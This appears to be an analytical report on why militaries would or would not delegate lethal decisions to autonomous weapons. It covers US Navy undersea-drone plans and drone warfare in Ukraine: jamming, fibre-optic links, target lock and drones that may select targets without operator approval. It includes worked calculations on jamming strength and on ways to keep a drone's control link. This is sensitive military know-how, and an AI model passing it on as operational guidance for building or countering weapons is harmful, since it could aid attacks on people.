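Even an accurate catalogue may not distinguish an enemy warship from a neutral one, since, as Sparrow and Lucas noted, the two may be of the same class. A machine would then need to work out the ship's nationality from its recent movements and behaviour. Sparrow and Lucas suggested that designers could avoid the problem by letting the machine fire only at ships that are firing, but conceded that this would make it much less useful for strikes or for closing off an area.

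They also doubted that accuracy alone would satisfy shipping companies. If captains refuse to enter waters where autonomous weapons operate, trade suffers even when the risk is tiny. Around 90 percent of world trade goes by sea, according to UNIDIR, so this could be expensive for countries outside the war.

The forecast is most plausible for weapons that would hunt submarines underwater, far from the coast. If navies were going to delegate attacks to weapons anywhere, their plans for anti-submarine UUVs would be a sensible place to look for evidence.

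### What the US Navy planned

Most of the public plans from this period are American. UNIDIR noted that few other states had been as open about their intentions for autonomous weapons, so what follows may not hold for Russia or China.

The US Navy's first UUV programme plan, in 1994, focused on finding mines secretly from submarines. A master plan followed in 2000. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) lists four uses the Navy planned for UUVs: reconnaissance, searching and surveying the seabed, helping other vessels communicate and navigate, and trailing submarines.

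The U.S. Navy's *The Navy Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV) Master Plan* (2004) expanded this to nine missions and ranked them by priority. Officers, engineers and academics had proposed eleven, but the Navy dropped two kinds of barrier patrol because it had more effective ways of doing them. Reconnaissance came first, since UUVs could enter defended areas and water too shallow for a submarine. Hunting mines came second, because UUVs would keep crews out of minefields and get the work done faster.

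Anti-submarine warfare was third, under a concept the Navy called "Hold at Risk". Another sensor would alert a UUV when a submarine left port or passed through a narrow strait, and the UUV would follow it and hand over the tracking to American forces. The Navy wanted this to work under any rules of engagement and without risking accidental escalation. A UUV with standing permission to attack could hardly meet that requirement because it would be usable only in a war, while an unarmed one could also follow submarines in peacetime or a crisis.

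Attack came last, under the name "time critical strike", which meant hitting a target within seconds of a sensor finding it. A UUV, or a store of weapons it had left on the seabed, would launch the weapon from close to the target. This would also draw the enemy's attention away from valuable ships, because a launch reveals where it came from. The concept did not require the UUV to find the target, but a firing order had to reach the launcher within seconds, which seawater makes very difficult when the launcher is submerged.

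The Navy ranked the missions by what the fleet and the nation needed, so the bottom ranking was not a moral objection. The Navy already had ships and aircraft that could launch missiles. It also described a more distant future in which UUVs would find, identify and destroy an enemy "all autonomously", though it admitted that this was futuristic.

RAND, an American research organisation, published *A Survey of Missions for Unmanned Undersea Vehicles* in 2009 with Navy sponsorship. It compared missions by military need, operational and technical risk, cost, and whether something other than a UUV could do the job. RAND evaluated time-critical strike but left it out of the seven missions it found most promising. The comparison with alternatives probably worked against attack missions in particular, since cruise missiles and crewed submarines can also carry out attacks, whereas there are few alternatives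 to a UUV for moving slowly through a minefield.

RAND also advised the Navy to launch more UUVs from surface ships and fewer from submarines. A vehicle with enough endurance could start outside the enemy's waters and travel in by itself. It would then spend longer out of contact, but none of RAND's preferred missions involved an attack.

When the Department of the Navy published its *Unmanned Campaign Framework* in 2021, American UUVs had been in use for about three decades. The Department described their work as mine warfare, reconnaissance and "intelligence preparation of the operational environment", which largely means surveying places where the Navy may have to fight. The table groups the missions by what the vehicle itself does.

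| | Sensing, surveying and tracking | Mine work | Support and deception | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Navy, 2004 (rank) | reconnaissance (1), tracking submarines (3), inspection (4), oceanography (5) | finding and clearing mines (2) | communication and navigation relay (6), delivering payloads (7), decoys and jamming (8) | time-critical strike (9) |
| RAND, 2009 (seven most promising) | placing surveillance sensors, watching coasts and harbours, oceanography, monitoring undersea infrastructure, tracking submarines, inspection | finding and clearing mines | none | none |
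| Department of the Navy, 2021 | reconnaissance, surveying future areas of operation | finding mines | carrying large payloads | none specified |

The mission lists are more consistent than one would expect from how the Navy organised its UUV work. *Mainstreaming Unmanned Undersea Vehicles into Future U.S. Naval Operations* (National Academies, 2016) found disparate UUV projects across the Navy, run for different communities with different interests. Their agreement suggests that sensing and mine work were the most useful things a UUV could do at the time.

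### Ambitions that stayed in the future

The Navy never promised to limit its UUVs to sensing. CIMSEC's *A Survey of Missions for Unmanned Undersea Vehicles*, a review of the RAND study, reports that in 2011 the Office of Naval Research hoped a new large-displacement UUV would lead to "fully autonomous" vehicles in difficult coastal waters. In 2014 the office announced plans to give it an anti-submarine package. Sparrow and Lucas often had this vehicle in mind when they wrote about armed UUVs, and they believed its development would eventually produce a machine that could do everything a crewed submarine does.

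The Navy's large-displacement programme had become Snakehead by 2021, and its first planned mission was surveying. Stefany, Kilby and Smith (2021), in *Department of the Navy Unmanned Systems*, told Congress that UUVs would help to fill gaps in anti-submarine warfare, anti-surface warfare and strike, among other areas. But the initial missions they gave for individual vehicles were reconnaissance, surveying and mine-hunting. The largest vehicle, Orca, had a payload bay for a "variety of missions" that they did not name. As in 2004, the Navy expected to want UUVs for attack later.

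In its 2021 plans, the Navy put the weapons on the surface instead. It wanted a large uncrewed ship that could cross oceans, stay out for weeks and serve as an extra missile magazine for the fleet. Stefany and colleagues said that a person would keep control of the ship's weapons. The Navy chose the surface partly because a ship can carry far more missiles than a UUV. Still, the forecast had treated the lack of communication underwater as a reason for autonomous weapons to appear there, and the Navy put its uncrewed missiles where radio works.

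Sea Hunter, a submarine-trailing vessel from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also stays on the surface, where it can report its position continuously and let a crewed ship or aircraft deal with the submarine. DARPA's goals included "autonomous interactions with an intelligent adversary". UNIDIR anticipated that readers might wonder whether these included attacks, and pointed to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which in Sea Hunter's case left the selection of targets to a human operator. By 2021 the vessel had travelled autonomously between San Diego and Pearl Harbor, and the Navy was using it for fleet exercises.

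Still, the Department of the Navy expected to delegate "some degree of autonomy" to weapon systems while keeping "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also listed limited or unreliable communication among the conditions that make autonomy critical. An official who wanted to arm a UUV could cite either passage.

### How a UUV reports instead of attacking

Most of the sensing and mine-hunting missions in these plans can follow the same routine. A typical return-to-report mission would go like this:

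1. Before launch, people choose the area, the route, the sensors and the time and place for the UUV to come up. They also tell it what to do if something breaks.
2. The UUV dives and follows the route, estimating its position from its own speed and heading.
3. Its sensors record what is there. Software may mark objects that look interesting and send the vehicle back for a second pass.
4. The UUV surfaces and sends a summary by satellite, or a crew recovers it and copies the full recording.
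5. Analysts examine the data. Sailors who use the Navy's Mk 18 mine-hunting UUVs do this after the mission, according to Stefany and colleagues, with software that helps them to recognise targets.
6. A commander decides whether to act, and sends divers, another vehicle, a ship or an aircraft. The UUV gets new instructions or goes home.

The machine may need a great deal of autonomy for steps 2 and 3, but no delegated lethal authority. An analyst wastes a few minutes if its software mistakes a rock for a mine, whereas if an armed UUV mistakes a ferry for a troopship, the passengers may drown before anyone ashore knows that it found a ship.

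This removes most of the pressure to delegate because it moves the decision to a place with a working link. It also adds delay, but that matters very little for a mine, a cable or the shape of a harbour, which will still be there next week. This largely explains why the missions on the Navy's lists could be so useful without any permission to attack.

### When the target will not wait

Return-to-report fails when the target will have gone before anyone can act on the report. A rough test is whether

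target speed × total delay ≤ search radius

where the total delay runs from the detection to the arrival of whatever is going to attack, and the search radius is how far from the reported position the attacker can still find the target.

Suppose a UUV detects a warship moving at 15 knots, and an aircraft can search out to 30 nautical miles from the reported position, so it has to arrive within two hours of the detection. If the UUV surfaces once a day, its report will be 12 hours old on average, and the warship could be 180 nautical miles away. The area to search would then be 36 times what the aircraft can cover.

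However, the UUV does not have to wait for its daily appointment. Rising from 100 metres at half a metre per second takes 200 seconds. If people then need 20 minutes to decide and the aircraft needs an hour to arrive, the total delay is about 83 minutes and the warship has moved 21 nautical miles, which is close enough. But the UUV has to transmit near an enemy warship and may not survive. In this example, seawater causes only about three minutes of the delay, and the rest of the 12 hours comes from a navy's choice to keep the UUV silent.

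The case is harder when no aircraft or ship can reach the target, which may be why the navy sent a UUV. The vehicle could carry its own torpedo and surface to ask permission to fire. But in the 20 minutes it takes people to decide, the warship covers 5 nautical miles, while a UUV at 3 knots covers 1. A torpedo with CAPTOR's range of about 4 nautical miles might no longer reach the ship. The commander could accept the loss of the target or give permission in advance. Advance permission would be very tempting in wartime, with a valuable ship in view and nothing else within range.

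Earlier warning would make the choice easier. A line of seabed sensors 50 nautical miles ahead of the warship, connected to the shore by cable, would give people more than three hours to decide before the ship reached the UUV's position, if the ship kept its course and the UUV could receive the order. RAND's list included placing sensors of this general kind. But Sparrow and Lucas expected navies to connect sensor arrays directly to armed UUVs waiting nearby, and the same equipment could then leave people out of the decision altogether.

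UNIDIR gave another reason to doubt that UUVs would remain scouts. Aerial drones also began with reconnaissance and were carrying weapons within years, and a navy might want to arm an expensive UUV just for self-defense. When the United States put missiles on its Predator drones, pilots could watch the target over a satellite link and decide when to fire, so arming the aircraft did not require delegating that decision to it. A navy could keep that arrangement with an armed, submerged UUV only by bringing it up to communicate with an operator.

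## Jamming over Ukraine and the ways of keeping a link, from 2022

Radio travels well through air, so an attack drone over Ukraine, unlike a submerged UUV, stays in contact unless a jammer drowns out its signals or something solid blocks them.

An FPV drone uses two radio signals, one to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and another to carry the drone's video to a receiver beside the pilot. Many larger drones also use satellite navigation to find their position.

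In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. At the drone, the strength of the jamming compared with the pilot's commands is therefore

jamming ÷ signal = (P_J ÷ P_S) × (d_S ÷ d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the pilot, d_J is the distance from the jammer to the drone, and d_S is the distance from the pilot to the drone. This assumes similar antennas and a clear path for both signals.

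If a drone is 10 km from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer, and both transmit with equal power, the jamming it receives is (10,000 ÷ 100)² = 10,000 times as strong as the commands, or 40 dB stronger. Halfway through the flight, the two signals were equally strong. Control often fails near the target because a vehicle worth attacking may well carry a jammer or stand close to one.

How near a drone can get to a jammer before losing its link depends on how much noise its receiver can tolerate. If the receiver can still read commands when the jamming is 100 times as strong as the pilot's signal (20 dB), and the jammer is 10 km from the pilot, the link fails about 900 metres from the jammer. At 25 m/s, the drone flies the last 36 seconds without a link.

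Video works differently because the receiver is with the pilot. A small jammer beside the target is 10 km from that receiver, no closer than the drone. A more powerful jammer can drown out the video from farther away. Suppose the drone transmits at 1 watt and a 100-watt jammer is 20 km from the pilot. When the drone is 1 km from the pilot, its video signal is four times as strong as the jamming, but at 10 km the jamming is 25 times as strong as the video. The picture can therefore get worse throughout the flight as the drone moves away from the pilot, wherever the target is.

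In *Ukraine’s DIY drones defy Russian jamming*, Schwennesen describes visiting a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026. Engineers there told him that the Russians were trying to blind pilots by filling their screens with "snow" and had little interest in seizing control of the drones. Russian jammers on high ground well behind the front scanned for video signals. He found that control links had held up well and that video was the weak point for both sides.

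Satellite navigation is the easiest of the three to jam. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so the signal from an equally powerful jammer 10 km from the drone would arrive 4 million times as strong. Most FPV drones avoid the problem by having no satellite receiver, and their pilots fly by landmarks.

Hills and buildings also cut links. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he explains that drones begin to lose contact as they descend towards a target, because obstacles come between them and a pilot up to 10 km away. A pilot can sometimes climb, point the drone at the target and let momentum carry it there, but this is too inaccurate to hit a doorway or basement entrance. To the pilot, the loss of contact may look much like jamming, but it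 would happen even if the enemy had no jammers.

### How many drones get through

Nobody publishes a consistent series of drone losses, and the available figures measure different things. *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month and found at least one major Russian jamming system for every 10 km of front. The loss figure, often cited together with the jamming figure, covers every kind of drone and every cause of loss, and it does not show how many drones flew.

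RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Robert Brovdi, who now commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, gave a matching figure while he led a drone regiment. He said in Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* that 20 to 40 percent of FPV drones on both sides reached and struck a target with the impact recorded. He blamed the failures on faulty electronics, early explosions and small-arms fire as well as jamming.

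The main figures for long-range drones come from two articles. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports on another RUSI study, and Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses* (2026) gives a Ukrainian officer's estimate.

| Period | Source | Drones covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RUSI | all Ukrainian drones, all causes of loss | about 10,000 lost a month |
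| 2024 | RUSI | Ukrainian FPV drones | 60–80% failed to reach the target |
| 2024–2025 | Jajcay | sorties by one FPV team | 43% hit and exploded |
| 2025 | Militarnyi | long-range drones sent at well-defended sites | about 10 arrived out of every 100–150 |
| 2026 | Defence Blog | long-range drones facing Russian air defences | 20–30% got through |

Only Jajcay's log separates jamming from other causes. Enemy jamming caused 31 percent of his team's sorties to fail, and Ukrainian jamming that the team had not been warned about caused another 3 percent to fail. At least 3 percent failed because of interference from other drones, and in about 10 percent the drone hit its target but the warhead did not explode. If these categories do not overlap, roughly 10 percent of sorties failed for other reasons, such as dead batteries and crashes.

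Jamming therefore caused about 60 percent of the failures (34 out of 57). If the jammed drones had otherwise done as well as the rest, the hit rate without jamming would have been about 65 percent instead of 43, and about a third of the sorties would still have failed. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent that CSIS attributes to autonomous navigation.

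The log may understate the effect of jamming, because Jajcay left out missions that his team declined, some of them because of interference. Including all declined missions lowers the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent. But his commanders sometimes insisted on flights when enemy jammers were almost certainly on, which raised the losses. He also served in one of the most active sectors of the front, so his figures may not hold elsewhere.

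Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, according to Army Technology (2026). Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre that draws on 38 interviews, puts Ukrainian use at an average of more than 200,000 drones a month. That gives a rough national rate of about one claimed hit for every three drones used, which fits Brovdi's range. But the hits include those by reusable bombers, each of which can strike many times, so the rate for FPV drones was probably lower.

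The official figures for 2026 are larger but no easier to interpret. *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* (Oliynyk, 2026) reports the defence minister's total up to 22 June, which nearly equals the total for all of 2025. *Ukrainian drones have changed the course of the war* (The Public, 2026) reports the commander-in-chief's figures for March of over 11,000 sorties a day and over 150,000 verified targets. Dividing the targets by the month's sorties would give a hit rate of 44 percent if every sortie were an attack, but some drones only scout or deliver supplies. Ukraine may be hitting more because it has more drones, because fewer of them fail, or both.

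### Keeping the radio link

The simplest way to counter a jammer is to change frequency. In 2023 most FPV drones received commands at around 868 or 915 MHz, according to Molloy, and by 2025 they were using frequencies from roughly 300 to 1,200 MHz. A jammer built for the old bands does not affect a drone operating outside them, and neither army has enough jammers to cover the whole range along the front.

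Frequency hopping protects the link further by having the drone and the pilot's transmitter switch channels many times a second in an order that both have stored. A jammer that cannot predict the next channel has to spread its noise across all of them. If it spreads its power evenly over 900 MHz and the drone listens to a channel 1 MHz wide, only 1/900 of the noise gets in, a reduction of about 30 dB. The signal from the jammer 100 metres away, which was 40 dB stronger than the pilot's, is now about 10 dB stronger.

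Video is harder to protect. Schwennesen saw Ukrainian engineers move it to frequencies above 7 GHz or hide it among satellite traffic. Digital video resists jamming better than analogue, but it costs more and can raise the delay from about 20 milliseconds to 100. A drone flying at 25 m/s then travels 2.5 metres, rather than half a metre, before the pilot sees the image, which is far enough to make the pilot miss a doorway.

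A relay drone hovering between the pilot and the attack drone can pass signals over a hill and strengthen them. A relay 2 km from the attack drone delivers commands 25 times as strong as a pilot 10 km away with the same power, a gain of 14 dB. Together with hopping, that would more than cancel the jammer's 40 dB advantage. The real gain is smaller, because a jammer can add power or concentrate on fewer channels, and a relay may repeat some of the noise it picks up. Still, engineers can reduce a 40 dB deficit, which is far smaller than the losses in seawater.

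Jamming also hurts the army that uses it. Jajcay writes that when Russian jammers were on, Russian drones could not fly in the area either, and that Ukrainian jammers sometimes grounded his own team for hours. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a RUSI paper based on visits to Ukrainian units, Watling (2025) finds that commanders may have to coordinate jamming with their own radios down to the level of a vehicle platoon. He concludes that jamming can deny an area to radio-controlled FPV drones, but an army that also wants to fly there cannot leave its jammers on all the time.

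A jammer is also a transmitter, so the enemy can locate and attack it. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a single drone to destroy a jamming station before the other FPV drones followed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* counts attacks on jamming and radar sites among the reasons for Ukraine's successes in the spring of 2026.

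Satellite terminals and mobile phone networks avoid the direct path between pilot and drone. A satellite terminal points a narrow beam at the sky, so most noise from the ground misses it. In the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), the military analyst Rob Lee describes Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, as relatively cheap and almost impossible to jam. But users depend on the company that runs it, and Russian forces, which have no comparable system, have now lost nearly all access.

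Mobile networks let operators control drones over very long distances with cheap parts. Schwennesen connects this technology with Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on targets up to 4,000 km away inside Russia. The obvious countermeasure is to switch the network off. The Kremlin has restricted mobile internet for its citizens, with no apparent effect on the drones.

### Fibre-optic cable

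A fibre-optic drone trails a hair-thin cable that carries commands and video as light. This link is immune to jamming and also works behind hills and in basements.

Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, first documented a Russian fibre-optic drone at the front on 7 March 2024. According to Molloy, Ukraine had copied it a week later. A Ukrainian manufacturer told her his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Typical ranges had reached 15 to 25 km by January 2026. More recent reports put the range at 40 to 50 km, and at up to 65 km for some Russian drones.

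On a fibre-optic drone, longer range means a smaller payload. Coated fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 km weighs about 1.4 kg without the reel. The largest explosive charge on the FPV drones that Jajcay describes weighed 1.5 kg. A 50 km cable weighs about 3.5 kg and needs a bigger drone.

Fibre prices rose about sixfold between late 2025 and March 2026, according to Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2026), because AI data centre builders and drone makers were competing for the same supply. One common type went from about $5 per kilometre to more than $30. Ukrainian manufacturers reported that the total cost of making a fibre-optic drone had roughly doubled, and some smaller firms stopped taking orders. China produces over 60 percent of the world's fibre, and Russia has had to import all of its fibre since a Ukrainian strike on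 its only fibre plant in spring 2025.

The Kyiv Independent puts a 50 km spool at around $2,500, up from $300, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. If the rest of the fibre-optic drone also costs $350, an army could buy eight radio-controlled drones for the price of one fibre-optic drone. Even with a hit rate of 20 percent, the eight would average more hits than one fibre-optic drone that never missed. This holds only within radio range and under patchy jamming. Under constant jamming, all eight might fail, and the cable would be worth the price. At 20 km the choice is closer, since the raw fibre costs $600 to $670 at the March price.

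Estimates of the share of drones that use fibre disagree. StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* gives 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, but does not explain where the numbers come from. The Kyiv Independent instead describes Ukraine as far less reliant on fibre than Russia, which is easier to believe because Russia has invested heavily in these drones. The 70 percent reported for Ukraine's National Guard covers only one service.

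The cable can snag on a tree or tangle if the drone circles or doubles back, and several pilots told Jajcay that they avoided fibre for this reason. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian drones had to fly slowly to protect their cables, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. The enemy can also still find and kill the pilot, even when the signal is secure.

Fibre also allows a drone to wait for a target. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes Russian "sleeper" drones that lie beside Ukrainian supply roads until a vehicle approaches. They work much like naval mines in a strait, except that a person watches through the camera and decides whether to attack.

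Jamming is therefore a fairly weak cause of delegated lethal authority in most attacks near the front. It is local and intermittent, and an army can keep a person in control by waiting, changing frequency, flying a relay, using a cable or destroying the jammer. Pilots seem to prefer to stay in control. One Ukrainian weapons officer told Watling that his pilots would never use target lock while they still had video, because target lock made them much less effective against most targets. Ukrainian industry is working on both links and autonomy. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, lists jam-resistant communications and target recognition among its priorities for drones, and describes military AI as still mainly "human-in-the-loop".

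### Where a better link runs out

A powerful jammer can break the link before the pilot has seen anything to attack. In the earlier example, a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter cut control about 900 metres away, when the pilot could probably already see the target and lock onto it. A jammer with 100 times the power would cut control at 5 km, where target lock is no help unless frequency hopping or a relay restores the link.

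Jammers that strong are easier to find, and they block more of their own side's drones. Watling reports that both armies have largely replaced big jamming vehicles with scattered antennas. But enough small jammers could cover a wide belt, and a drone crossing it might be out of contact for several minutes. Any pressure from jamming to let FPV drones choose their own targets would be strongest there.

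Distance causes a similar difficulty for drones that hunt vehicles far behind the front. The Kyiv Independent describes Ukrainian Hornet drones searching for Russian supply trucks up to 160 km behind the line, far beyond the reach of any fibre-optic cable. A truck will have moved by the time a drone reaches coordinates chosen before launch, so either a person has to spot it through the camera or the drone has to find it itself. A satellite link lets a person do the spotting. Russia doesn't have Starlink and has to depend on relays and phone networks at such distances, so it has a stronger reason than Ukraine to automate the search.

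Some mid-range weapons already fly without a pilot. Watling calls them "powered bombs" and describes models that navigate by terrain, camera or satellite, and others that home in on a target's radio emissions. If a crew launches an emission-homing model at whatever is transmitting in an area, the weapon selects the target. Ukrainian units told Watling that powered bombs in general had a low success rate and were easy to shoot down, though firing many of them exposed air defences and used up their missiles.

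Deep strikes are the clearest case of drones that fly beyond the range of their links without choosing their own targets. Ukraine launched 110 long-range drones in January 2024 and 7,000 in March 2026, according to Molloy. A drone flying 1,400 km at 150 km/h is in the air for more than nine hours. But most of these drones attack refineries, depots and factories, which do not move, so people can choose the target and plan the route before launch. The drone only has to find its way there, but that is difficult when jammers block satellite navigation.

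Militarnyi attributes the low arrival rate of long-range drones at well-defended sites mainly to air defence, so better links would not save most of the drones that fail. Jamming does more harm to weapons that depend on satellite signals near the front. The hit rate of GMLRS, an American guided rocket, fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to often about 8 percent in 2025, as Russia jammed its navigation and learned to shoot it down.

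The shortage of pilots is a separate problem. An FPV pilot flies one drone at a time, and Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact in good conditions. If ten trucks cross a stretch of road in that time, nine get past. Watling observed that Ukrainian operators could see far more targets than they could hit, although he also heard that FPV drones could be used much better alongside a wider mix of weapons.

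Pilots are also slow to replace. According to Jajcay, the basic Ukrainian course takes about five weeks, and becoming highly skilled can take months. Russian forces hunt Ukrainian drone crews. Russia also has trouble recruiting. A Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that the Russian drone forces had recruited only 16 percent of the people they wanted over four months.

With a good link, pilots can be spread more evenly across sectors. In March 2026 Ukrainian pilots shot down Russian attack drones with remotely flown interceptors, in one case from up to 500 km away. The Snake Island Institute notes that pilots can now switch between sectors as attacks develop, while technical crews still prepare the drones at each launch site. Pilots who would otherwise be idle can therefore help, but each can still steer only one drone at a time.

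One person can direct several drones at once only if software does more of the flying. The software could fly the drones to the area and complete the attacks while the person picked each target from the video, which would be target lock on a larger scale. If picking a target takes 20 seconds, one person could pick 45 in the 15 minutes that Jajcay's team needed for a single sortie. An army would therefore need a great many drones, or very few people, before a shortage of pilots became a reason to let software choose the targets too.

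## From following a chosen target to choosing one in Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 both armies in Ukraine have moved parts of the drone pilot's job into software. Target lock only finishes an attack that a person began. Other programs navigate without satellites, point out possible targets to a pilot and, if some disputed reports are right, choose a target without a person's approval. People decide less at each step, but jamming is not always the reason.

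### Following what a pilot picked

A target-lock program starts with the patch of the image that the pilot marked. In each new video frame, it finds the best match for that patch and steers the drone to keep it centered. The object appears to grow and change shape as the drone approaches, so the program must keep updating its stored image. If it mistakenly matches a bush or a shadow, it may store that instead and steer the drone into it.

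The Lancet-3 is a Russian attack drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Russia first used machine vision in this drone in mid to late 2023, and its target lock had glitches that winter. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Lancet lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage suggests that Lancets struck some artillery and rocket launchers, but Western experts soon questioned how automated the drone was.

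Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. The Fourth Law's TFL-1, which takes over for the last 500 metres, and the VGI-9 are both target-lock systems. Manufacturers described the VGI-9 to CSIS as one of the most widely used, and they say it can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h.

These are makers' claims, and not every maker agrees. In May 2025, one Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". According to the Institute for the Study of War's account of his remarks, quadcopters had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. This does not quite contradict the figure for the TFL-1, since a pilot can mark an indistinct shape that the software could not recognise by itself, but it suggests that 500 metres requires good conditions.

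### Where the CSIS hit rates come from

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but this estimate is mainly about target lock. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces use the term "last-mile navigation" for guidance that takes over once the drone is within sight of the target and the operator has confirmed it. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that a drone does better when it also chooses what to attack.

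The low figure comes from operators at the front, who told CSIS that the success rate for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones is only 10 to 15 percent. The high figure has a weaker basis, because the paper's summary doesn't give the number of flights, the dates or the military unit involved. The paper also describes strikes within a "reasonable radius", so some strikes counted as successes might be misses for a pilot aiming at an open hatch.

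The size of the gain depends heavily on the skill of the pilot used for comparison. The two ranges imply an improvement of between 3.5 times (70 ÷ 20) and 8 times (80 ÷ 10), although CSIS says three to four. But its interviewees put the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30 to 50 percent, which would make the improvement only 1.4 to 2.7 times.

Much of the benefit may therefore come from helping beginners fly like experts, which would be useful even without jamming. Soldiers can learn to operate the automated systems in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS, whereas Jajcay's basic FPV course took about five weeks.

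Few drones had these features at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. If those 10,000 had hit 75 percent of the time and all the others 15 percent, the overall hit rate would have been 15.3 percent. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army had used AI drones at scale. Both had focused on fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and already worked.

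### Navigating by the ground below

A drone must get near its target before it can lock onto anything, and jamming of satellite navigation can stop it from getting there. A camera can solve this problem in two ways.

The simpler way is to estimate the drone's movement from how the ground passes beneath it, but the errors add up. If the estimate is wrong by 2 percent of the distance flown, the drone is 280 metres off after 14 km and 28 km off after 1,400 km.

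The other way to find the drone's position is to compare its camera images with stored images of the route. Each good match removes the error that has built up. This requires ground with recognisable features, and snow or a new crater can change how the ground looks.

Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian drones use terrain matching both near the front and for deep strikes into Russia. Russia's V2U, a small fixed-wing attack drone, also compares its camera picture with stored terrain images. Ukrainian intelligence thinks it probably does so because Ukraine is good at jamming satellite navigation, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*.

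People still decide where the drone goes and what it attacks. But terrain matching lets a drone reach places where no pilot can see through its camera, so somebody has to decide in advance what it may do there. Terrain matching also requires a camera and a fairly powerful computer on board, which are most of what a drone needs to recognise targets.

### Pointing out targets to a pilot

Engineers can train software on thousands of labelled pictures until it recognises categories such as "truck" or "person". On a drone, the software checks each frame of video and draws a box around anything that resembles one of its categories. The pilot then picks a box or ignores them all.

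ZIR, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its software detects targets from 1 km away. Its categories include civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, artillery and infantry. In October 2026, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a report for Radio Svoboda, quoted an enthusiastic description of this kind of help, saying that you may not even see the target, but the AI sees it from a kilometre away and puts a little square on it. The report's title continues "without an operator", but the description clearly involves someone watching the screen.

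With target lock alone, a pilot picks something he has seen and judged for himself. But when the software boxes a possible target that he cannot make out, he is approving the software's identification, like an officer who reads "probable frigate, 85 percent" and never sees the ship. He may also come to rely on the boxes, although a Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see.

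In about May 2026, a New York Times profile of Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described AI in Ukrainian weapons as still at an early stage. As Dnes.bg's *Настъпват роботите-убийци* relays it, AI was most useful for recognising targets, for example by helping a pilot spot a camouflaged tank in a forest.

Jamming has little to do with automatic detection. The pilot needs working video to see the boxes that the software draws around objects, so they are useless to him if a jammer cuts the picture. The main reasons for automatic detection are camouflage, eye fatigue and too much footage to review. But once a drone can detect objects and follow any one of them, the only thing it still needs to choose a target itself is a rule that replaces the pilot's click.

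### Searching without a pilot

When a drone chooses its own target, people write the rule for that choice before launch. ZIR told CSIS that it was working towards a drone that flies, detects and attacks independently. Several other companies, soldiers and officials have described drones that may already do so.

The V2U has the longest history of such reports. It has been in combat since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. In May 2025 a Ukrainian radio specialist described a group of six Russian drones with differently coloured wings, apparently so that they could recognise each other. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day and that they selected targets without an operator approving the strike. It does not name the model, but the terrain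 matching and the Nvidia Jetson computer suggest the V2U.

At that rate Russia would have launched between 900 and 1,500 in a month, a large number for a test. However, Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a translation of a New York Times report from August 2026, dates the first self-targeting tests on the V2U to only a few months before May 2026. It also reports that some V2U tests covered only the last part of the flight. If both accounts are about the V2U, they differ by about a year on when it began choosing targets.

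Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that it was using the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that the drone's software can pick out a particular target from a database, lock onto it and guide the drone to impact, with or without a pilot and even under jamming. In the brigade's description, "without a pilot" could mean either that the drone searches alone or only that it finishes an attack after the link fails.

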